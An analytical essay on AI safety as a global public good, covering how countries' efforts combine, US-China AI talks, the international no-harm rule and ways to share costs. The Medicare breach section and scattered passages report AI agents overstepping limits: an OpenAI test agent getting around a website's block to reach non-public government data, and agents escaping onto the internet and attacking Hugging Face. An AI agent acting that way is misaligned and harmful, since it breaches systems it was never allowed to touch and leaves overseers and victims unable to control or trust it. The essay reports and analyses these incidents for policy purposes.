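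Countries have still supplied some global public goods. They eradicated smallpox and have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but they have done much less about climate change. The results differ partly because countries' efforts combine differently for each problem.

### Five ways to combine efforts

In the usual theory of public goods, the amount provided is the sum of everyone's contributions. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods work differently. He imagined a low, round island where each resident owns a slice of the coast and builds the sea wall there. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so extra height anywhere else protects nobody. In another example, several anti-missile batteries fire at one missile headed for a city, and the city survives if the best shot hits.

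Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 6 and 2. The protection they get depends on which rule applies.

| Protection depends on | Formula | Efforts of 9, 6 and 2 | If the 9 rises to 10 | If the 2 rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| The weakest effort | min(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The best effort | max(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) | 9 | 10 | 9 |

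Climate change depends on total emissions across all countries. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others.

Free riding is less tempting when everyone's protection depends on the country that does least, because a country that falls below the rest loses as much protection as everybody else. The usual problem is that some country can't afford to keep up. The last natural case of smallpox was in Somalia in 1977, and until then every other country had to keep guarding against the disease. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

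With a best-effort good, such as deflecting an asteroid, one capable country is enough. Each may wait for another to act, but at least one will probably find the job worth doing for its own benefit. Agreeing on who decides can be harder. For example, a single country might be able to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which its neighbours might not want.

Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* adds two more types, which AI Impacts takes up. In mutual restraint, countries refrain from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. This requires no shared budget, but it is hard to enforce because a country can gain by breaking the agreement. In coordination, countries all do the same thing, such as using one standard for oil tankers. Once enough countries adopt a standard, the rest gain by joining, so nobody has to force them. De Neufville similarly distinguishes coordination problems, in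 which individual and collective interests mostly align, from competitive ones, in which they diverge.

### When any one source can cause a catastrophe

Some AI risks don't quite fit any of the three formulas, because several developers in different countries could each cause a catastrophe on their own. If the sources are independent and *p* is the chance that a given source causes one, then

Chance of no catastrophe = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

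Suppose three developers have a 1, 1 and 10 per cent risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance of no catastrophe is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 88.2 per cent. Halving the largest risk raises it to about 93.1 per cent, while halving one of the small risks raises it only to about 88.7 per cent. Even removing both small risks would raise it only to 90 per cent.

The most dangerous developer matters most here, as with a weakest-effort good, but the careful developers' efforts also count. When risks are small, the chance of a catastrophe is close to their sum. In this example the sum is 12 per cent and the exact figure is 11.8. Removing one percentage point of risk therefore helps about as much at a careful developer as at a reckless one, though the reckless one has more to remove and can probably do it more cheaply. Many small risks can also outweigh a large one. Twenty developers with a risk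 of 1 per cent each would together create about an 18 per cent chance of a catastrophe.

Whether countries' efforts add up depends on how large the risks are. Suppose two countries each run a project that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If one country stops, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe rises from 81 to 90 per cent, and if the other stops too, it rises to 100. Each decision contributes about the same amount, so the efforts roughly add up. But if each project had a 90 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the first country to stop would raise the chance of avoiding one only from 1 to 10 per cent, and the second would raise it from 10 to 100. A country that stopped alone would leave most of the danger in place, just as a high sea wall gives little protection when the wall next to it is low.

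The formula fails if the risks have a common cause. Developers often copy one another's methods, so their models may share a flaw. If the same flaw gives three developers a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and it would affect either all of them or none, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 per cent. If each had a separate, independent flaw with the same risk, the chance would be 73 per cent. With a shared flaw, one discovery could remove the danger for all three, so the best research effort would matter more.

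### Where the parts of AI safety fit

AI safety includes goods of all five types. The examples in the third column come from Barrett's scheme.

| Part of AI safety | Protection depends on | Similar case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing shared software | Total effort | Cutting greenhouse gases | Countries leave the work to others |
| Discovering a safety method | Best effort | Defence against asteroids | Others may not use the discovery |
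| Securing models against theft | Weakest effort | Securing nuclear materials | Some developers can't or won't keep up |
| Limiting dangerous training | Mutual restraint | Bans on nuclear tests | Breaking the limit may pay and be hard to detect |
| Agreeing on safety tests | Coordination | Standards for oil tankers | Some countries may want an easier test |

AI Impacts likewise treats the technical problem of controlling superintelligent AI as a best-effort good, comparable to asteroid defence. It expects that governments in charge of AI development would seriously try to solve the problem if they were not racing. The comparison is a little too hopeful. Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that did not help. One laboratory can discover a control method for the whole world, but people are safe only if every developer whose model could do serious harm uses it.

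Security against theft depends on the least secure developer, but only among those with comparable models. A thief who wants a frontier model will look for the worst-guarded one, so the best security in California achieves little if a similar model sits on an unprotected server elsewhere. Poor security at a laboratory with an obsolete model hardly matters. Security also helps little once a developer has published a comparable model for anyone to download, so developers would have to limit what they publish too.

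Limits on training are harder to check than a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments in other countries can detect the tremors from a nuclear explosion, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look from outside like one serving customers. AI Impacts sees some hope that a taboo could develop around superintelligence, like the one on using nuclear weapons, if all the countries capable of building it understood the danger. The nuclear taboo has held since 1945, even in wars where a nuclear state could have gained a military advantage by breaking it. But a country could train a dangerous model in secret, whereas everyone would know if it used a nuclear weapon.

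AI Impacts uses the term "mutual restraint" mainly for a different danger, which is that leaders who control superintelligent AI might seize its benefits for their own country or political allies. Other countries would fear this and race to build it first, sacrificing safety. Limits on training would therefore be easier to keep if countries also had some assurance that the winner would share the benefits.

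Blomquist and colleagues divide the field into technical, knowledge and institutional layers according to what a safeguard is, whereas Barrett's types depend on how countries' contributions combine. One layer can contain several types. The technical layer, for instance, includes both a testing tool, which one country can invent for everybody, and the reliability of AI systems, which every developer has to ensure for itself. Barrett's types are more useful for a treaty because they show whether the parties need money, enforcement or only a common rule.

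Blomquist and colleagues point out that rules for nuclear power, aviation and food safety mostly began within individual countries and became international later. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, led to safety improvements in the United States that eventually contributed to international standards. The researchers think AI safety could follow the same path, which would also keep responsibility clear at each level. This seems right for tests and incident reporting, since one country can start alone and others can copy what works. This path is riskier for limits on dangerous training, because the accident that persuades other countries to act could itself be catastrophic.

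These classifications also depend on how many countries matter. In 2016, AI Impacts wrote about a future in which governments would lead AI development, and thought India, Brazil or Russia might rival the United States by the time superintelligence was within reach. In 2026, companies lead, and most of the strongest models come from the United States and China. A limit on frontier training could therefore achieve a great deal if only those two governments supported it, and two parties can negotiate and monitor each other more easily than 190 can.

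However, a government can keep a promise about private developers only as far as it has power over them, and no court can enforce the main federal safety agreement with American developers. Development may also become less concentrated. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match the cyber abilities of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI is right, an agreement between two countries could cover most of the risk when they sign it but much less a few years later.

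### When one country would pay alone

Mancur Olson, whose work with Zeckhauser explained free riding in NATO, called some groups "privileged" in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A privileged group has at least one member who gains enough from a public good to pay for all of it. In a valley that floods, the owner of a large riverside factory might build the wall alone, and the other households would get it free. A member will pay if

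*V* > *C*

where *V* is the good's value to that member alone and *C* is its whole cost. None of the ten countries at the start of this section would buy the $10 billion safeguard, because each values it at $4 billion. A country that valued it at $25 billion would buy it without help, though it would stop there if a further improvement was worth more to the world than it cost but not to that country.

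The United States seems to meet Olson's condition for some safeguards. Shulman and Thornley estimate that their proposed measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than the value of the American lives saved. The United States would therefore gain more than it spent even if it gave no weight to foreigners and no other country paid, though this is less certain for the AI measures alone. China has about four times as many people, so the same fall in a worldwide risk would save about four times as many lives there. China could therefore meet the condition too, even if its government valued each life much less.

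Blomquist and colleagues apply Olson's idea to great powers, which they think may contribute to AI safety while acting independently. A state could enforce standards that mainly protect its own people and technological advantage, and other countries would still benefit. They warn that uncoordinated decisions by great powers could also intensify a race and undo some of that benefit.

The fear of falling behind can change a state's decision. Suppose two states can each adopt a safeguard that costs $10 billion. The table gives one state's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, under three sets of assumptions. In the first two rows, each safeguard is worth $25 billion to each state. In the third, protection requires both safeguards, which together are worth $50 billion to each state. The rows with a race also assume that a state that adopts a safeguard alone falls behind and loses $20 billion,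 while its rival gains the same amount.

| | Both adopt it | It adopts alone | Only its rival adopts | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Efforts add up, no race** | +40 | +15 | +25 | 0 |
| **Efforts add up, race** | +40 | −5 | +45 | 0 |
| **Protection needs both, race** | +40 | −30 | +20 | 0 |

Without a race, the state gains by adopting the safeguard whatever its rival does, so it would pay for it alone. A race reverses this when a lead over the rival is worth more than the $15 billion the state would otherwise gain from acting alone. Each state then gains by skipping the safeguard whatever the other does, so neither adopts it, even though each would be $40 billion better off if both did. Companies face the same trap when precautions cost them sales.

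In the third row, the state does best by copying its rival. If the rival adopts the safeguard, the state gains $40 billion by adopting it too and only $20 billion by racing ahead. An agreement can then hold without penalties if each side can see what the other is doing. Very large risks resemble this case, because a country that stops alone leaves most of the danger in place. Two governments might therefore find it easier to keep a limit on training if both thought a catastrophe was likely than if both thought it was very unlikely.

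American and Chinese statements suggest that both countries value speed highly. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, slowing down would make America less safe as well as poorer. That may be true for defending American networks, but the same argument gives China a reason to catch up.

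In China, Gao Wen, a member of the country's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that development matters more than anything else. According to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum, he and other Chinese experts rejected American executives' calls to slow down. They were more open to safeguards that wouldn't change the overall pace. Gao favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. We can't tell from public remarks what either government would accept in private, but these leave more room for agreement on tests and reporting than on speed.

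### The dialogue between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have so far talked mostly about tests and reporting. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. At talks in the United States in September 2026, they held the first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, both sides announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese one, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

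An incident channel between governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, China might think the US government had attacked it. A quick warning would help both countries. But reporting isn't purely a coordination problem, because a government that sends a warning admits that one of its developers has lost control of a system, and may reveal what that system can do.

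The details therefore matter, and the governments have published few of them. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster set out three subjects for the November talks:

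- **Definitions:** which risks count as major, and what behaviour by a model counts as a serious loss of control.
- **Reporting:** which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it fails to report them.
- **Participation:** how to involve China fully and hear from more countries.

Agreeing on definitions is a coordination problem, because neither side gains much from using a different scale. Agreeing on consequences for failing to report would be more ambitious, since each government would have to accept consequences for hiding its own developers' mistakes.

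The talks could also lead to shared tests. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Countries can exchange methods easily, but a binding requirement to use them would be harder to agree on because it could delay a release. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argued that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system.

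The leaders came closest to mutual restraint at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The terms are also vague. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it. The agreement could still start a norm, though for now neither side could easily tell if the other broke it.

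Competition over computing power continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trade restrictions can help enforce a treaty. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, bans trade with non-members in the chemicals it controls, which gave countries a reason to join. Access to chips could provide a similar incentive in an AI agreement if countries received it in return for accepting limits on training. The US restrictions serve mainly to preserve a lead, so they offer China no such reward.

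It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date, and on 24 November Caixin still described the meeting as due that month. News coverage up to 4 December doesn't seem to mention it, but the governments may have met without publicising the talks. A delay of a few weeks would matter less than failing to agree on the rules for reporting incidents.

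Even a successful agreement between the United States and China would leave most countries out of the negotiations. Limits on dangerous training would also make people in Kenya and Brazil safer, but their governments would have no say in how much risk the two powers accepted. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), but Trump has rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. A wider forum would give more countries a voice, though it could not make either power accept a limit it had refused in private talks.

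## What states owe people in other countries

Kenya and Brazil have no vote on how much AI risk the United States and China accept, but their people may still have a claim on both governments. That claim could rest on the contribution argument, that every state should help pay for a good all of them enjoy. It could also rest on the no-harm argument, that a state must stop activities on its territory from seriously harming people elsewhere.

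Suppose ten towns take their drinking water from a river, and a chemical works in the highest town might poison it. Under the contribution argument, all ten towns should pay to make the works safe, because they all need clean water. Under the no-harm argument, the highest town must make the works safe, and the other nine owe nothing. Kenya, which has no frontier developer, would owe a share of the cost of AI safety under the first argument but very little under the second. The United States has several of the leading developers but only about 4 per cent of the world's people, so it would pay a small share if countries contributed by population.

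International law supports the no-harm argument much more strongly. In its July 2025 opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice did recognise a general duty to cooperate in protecting the environment, but this duty doesn't set any state's share of the cost.

### The no-harm rule

The rule began with a dispute over a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes crossed the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that "no State has the right to use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another country, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the damage although it didn't own the smelter.

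The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea outside pollution in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the duty in more detail in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm abroad. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it isn't serious. The Commission considers probability and severity together, so a small chance of a disaster counts. The test is what a properly informed observer would have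 known, so an operator's underestimate of the danger doesn't excuse the government.

The state where the activity takes place must try to prevent the harm or at least minimise the risk. It must also notify any states the activity may affect and, in an emergency, warn them without delay. Those states have a right to be consulted, but they cannot veto the activity.

The Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023). They therefore bind states only where they restate a duty that already exists in customary international law.

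The 2025 climate opinion isn't binding either, but all fifteen judges supported it, and Slaughter and May's *ICJ Advisory Opinion on States' climate-related obligations* describes such opinions as highly persuasive. The court held that the no-harm rule applies when many states and companies cause harm together, even if nobody can work out each state's share. It rejected some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage from one country to another. States owe the no-harm duty to the international community as a whole, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*.

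### Due diligence and private companies

A state satisfies the rule through due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. It doesn't have to guarantee that no harm occurs. The International Court of Justice expects a state to regulate public and private operators, enforce its rules, assess risks, look for scientific evidence and consult other states where appropriate. The standard is stricter when the possible harm is more likely or more severe. It also depends on what a state can afford, so a poor country may meet it with measures that would be inadequate in a rich one.

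A company's actions don't automatically count as the state's own. But the state may be responsible if it fails to regulate the company with due diligence, as Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains. If a government inspects an AI developer properly and the developer still has an accident, the government has probably done its duty. If it never inspects anyone, it may have breached that duty, even if no official had anything to do with the model.

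The International Law Commission gives two examples. In 1986, chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, and Switzerland accepted responsibility for having regulated its pharmaceutical industry too loosely. The second example dates from the American Civil War, when British shipbuilders supplied the Confederacy with warships, including the *Alabama*, although Britain was neutral. Britain later argued that due diligence meant only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The arbitrators objected that a neutral state must change its laws if they are too weak.

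Under that reasoning, a government that relies on voluntary promises from AI developers couldn't defend itself by saying it had no legal power to stop a dangerous test, because it could have passed a law.

### Where the law may not reach AI

The International Law Commission's articles apply only to harm that comes from an activity's "physical consequences", a condition meant to exclude the effects of economic policy. In the commentary's example of a weapons store, the articles cover the risk that the store will explode but not the risk that somebody will fire the weapons in a war. An AI agent that escaped from a test and shut down a foreign power station would resemble the explosion, though lawyers could argue about whether running software is physical in the sense the Commission requires. A terrorist who used a model to design a virus would be more like a soldier firing the weapons. Copying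 files from a foreign server may have no physical consequences.

The climate opinion deals with the environment, so it doesn't settle what states owe one another over computer systems. The *Corfu Channel* rule isn't limited to the environment, but a state breaks it only if it knows what is happening. Governments also disagree about whether the rule binds them online. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN listed a similar rule for computer networks as a voluntary norm.

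Evidence is another difficulty. The court set a strict standard for climate change because the risk is "indisputably established", which nobody could claim about an AI catastrophe. But it also accepted the precautionary approach as a guide, which means that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty doesn't justify postponing cost-effective measures. States must also actively seek the information needed to judge a risk. If courts applied these standards to AI, a government would find it hardest to excuse failing to test models or collect incident reports.

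It may be unclear which state is responsible, because a developer can have its offices in one country and its data centre in another. The International Law Commission gives priority to the state where the activity takes place, and expects every state to comply when several have jurisdiction. That is sensible in principle, but each government may leave inspection to the other.

### The Medicare breach

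In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine online, as part of an internal test, so it didn't have to escape onto the internet like the agents that attacked Hugging Face the following month. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way around the block.

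The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public. It also read parts of the site's program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The table is based on Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

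| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
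| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in late September and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report it. OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

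Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff chose the inbox because they had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical people. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told New South Wales about a more recent hack within 48 hours.

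Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian government websites. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

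According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November but didn't publish the review's findings. One recommendation is to consider making it compulsory to report AI safety incidents within a set time. The government also plans to set up a new regulator and may create an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

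Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law. That is not a court's finding, and the police hadn't investigated. They told the parliamentary inquiry that nobody had formally reported a crime.

### What the company and the two governments owed

The no-harm rule binds states, so OpenAI's obligations came from national law and ordinary morality. It owed Australia reasonable care before the test. In late May its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, so it had some reason to expect trouble from an agent with fewer safeguards than its public models. After the breach it owed Australia a prompt warning, especially since nobody else was likely to give one. Checking the facts might justify a few days' delay, but OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording the breach to warn it. OpenAI seems to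 have broken no reporting law, because such disclosures were still voluntary, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes.

The legal case against the United States over this one breach is weak. The harm was minor and probably not physical, and it isn't clear that American officials knew in time to act. The case looks stronger if it covers OpenAI's testing as a whole, which led to incidents at more than 100 organisations. The International Court of Justice tells states to consider the combined effect of activities that may seem harmless one at a time.

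Once the attack on Hugging Face became public in July, a diligent government would have asked OpenAI whether its agents had broken in anywhere else. It would also have wanted developers to report such incidents, since it can't warn another country about a breach it hasn't heard of.

Australia's main duty was to its own people, and it could have done better. The portal was old, staff took about 36 hours to notice the email, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. None of this excuses OpenAI. Australia also has a small no-harm duty to other countries, because intruders can use a badly protected server to attack them.

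The contribution argument does little to sort out these responsibilities. Australia gains when OpenAI contains its agents, so on that argument it should help pay for the containment. Under the no-harm argument, OpenAI would pay and the US government would be responsible for supervising it, which seems much fairer. But the contribution argument fits work that protects everyone from attackers of unknown origin. If Australia's investigators learn how to spot such intrusions, they have good reason to share the method even with countries that could never help Australia in return.

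### Who gains from calling safety a global good

Cases like this support Blomquist and colleagues' warning that calling safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of leading developers and states. At the Sydney hearing, for example, Kwon suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. That is good advice, but it moves part of the cost of OpenAI's mistakes onto possible victims.

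A second objection is that poor countries may have to pay for a danger they did little to create. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate change, where the poorest tenth of the world's people have produced less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. Safety rules could also delay AI that would help a poor country's economy. Some people reply that safe AI will eventually make every country richer, but the researchers doubt that a developing country can rely on this if it has no part in writing the rules.

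Calling AI safety a public good may also hide unequal power. A few governments could design rules that suit their own companies and present those rules as benefiting humanity. The paper cites an account of the Paris climate negotiations in which powerful states weakened binding commitments that mattered most to small, vulnerable ones. It also reports a criticism that public-goods economics, by treating the problem as a market failure, draws attention away from unequal access. Critics made this argument about Covid-19 vaccines.

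These objections are reasons to use the label "public good" carefully, but they don't refute the claim that protection from a catastrophe is a public good, because who benefits from it doesn't determine who should pay for it or make the decisions.

### Common but differentiated duties

The standard reply in climate law to complaints about unequal burdens is the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Every state has a duty to act, but states that contributed more to the problem or can do more about it have a heavier duty. The International Court of Justice treats the principle as a guide to interpreting states' duties, not as a source of new ones.

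For AI, the principle addresses the worry about dilution fairly well. The United States and China would have the heaviest duties because they host most of the leading developers, while Kenya might only have to secure its own networks and report attacks. Poor countries would not have to pay an equal share, and rich ones might have to help them. The Paris Agreement already requires developed countries to provide money for climate measures in developing ones.

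It is difficult to decide how obligations should differ between countries. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for listed countries, most of them rich. China, which later became the largest emitter, had no target. A fixed list for AI could become outdated much faster. It could also encourage what Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with looser rules, and a dangerous model is just as dangerous in a poor country.

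It would be better to impose the strictest duties on every country that hosts frontier training. Each would have to meet the same standard of containment, however poor it is. A country that couldn't inspect a developer could ask for help or refuse to host it. Countries could still pay different amounts.

The principle does much less to address unequal power, because the strongest states can also dominate the negotiation over which country owes what.

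### Three ways to divide the bill

Suppose three countries need a safety programme that costs $10 billion a year. Arland has most of the AI developers, Berland is the richest, and Corland is poor and populous. An AI disaster would be equally dangerous to everyone in all three.

| | People | Income per person | National income | Share of the risk it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arland** | 150 million | $20,000 | $3 trillion | 80% |
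| **Berland** | 100 million | $60,000 | $6 trillion | 20% |
| **Corland** | 250 million | $4,000 | $1 trillion | 0% |

They could divide the cost by the risk each creates, by the number of people the programme protects in each, or by national income.

| Who pays | Arland | Berland | Corland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Those who create the risk** | $8 billion | $2 billion | $0 |
| **Those who benefit** | $3 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
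| **Those able to pay** | $3 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |

Under each rule, a different country pays the most. Only the rule that charges countries for the risk they create rewards caution. If Arland halved the risk it creates, its share would fall from 80 to 67 per cent under this rule but stay the same under the other two. The weakness of this rule is that somebody has to measure the risk, and Arland would dispute any figure. Arland might also point out that people in Berland and Corland use its AI.

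The rule would probably need a treaty as well. The International Court of Justice found that "polluter pays" isn't a general rule between states. The duty to prevent harm has a similar effect, though, because a state that must control its developers has to pay for doing so or make them pay.

Charging those who benefit would take a larger share of income from people in poorer countries. Everyone would pay $20, which is 0.5 per cent of an average income in Corland and 0.03 per cent in Berland. The result also depends on how the countries measure benefit. If they measure it by what people are willing to pay for protection, and people in all three countries would give the same share of their income, Corland's bill would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion, the same as under ability to pay. Corland could afford that bill more easily, but calculating it this way means valuing a life in Berland fifteen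 times as much as one in Corland.

Charging countries by income avoids putting a price on lives and takes 0.1 per cent of income from each. But Berland then pays the most for a danger that comes mainly from Arland, and the charge gives Arland no reason to reduce that danger.

It seems fairest to divide part of the cost by the risk each country creates and the rest by income. If the programme spends $6 billion on testing and containing the developers' models, divided by risk, and $4 billion on repairing shared software and defending hospitals, divided by income, Arland pays $6 billion, Berland $3.6 billion and Corland $0.4 billion. Corland would then pay 4 per cent of the total although half of the people at risk live there, so votes on the programme shouldn't depend on how much each country pays.
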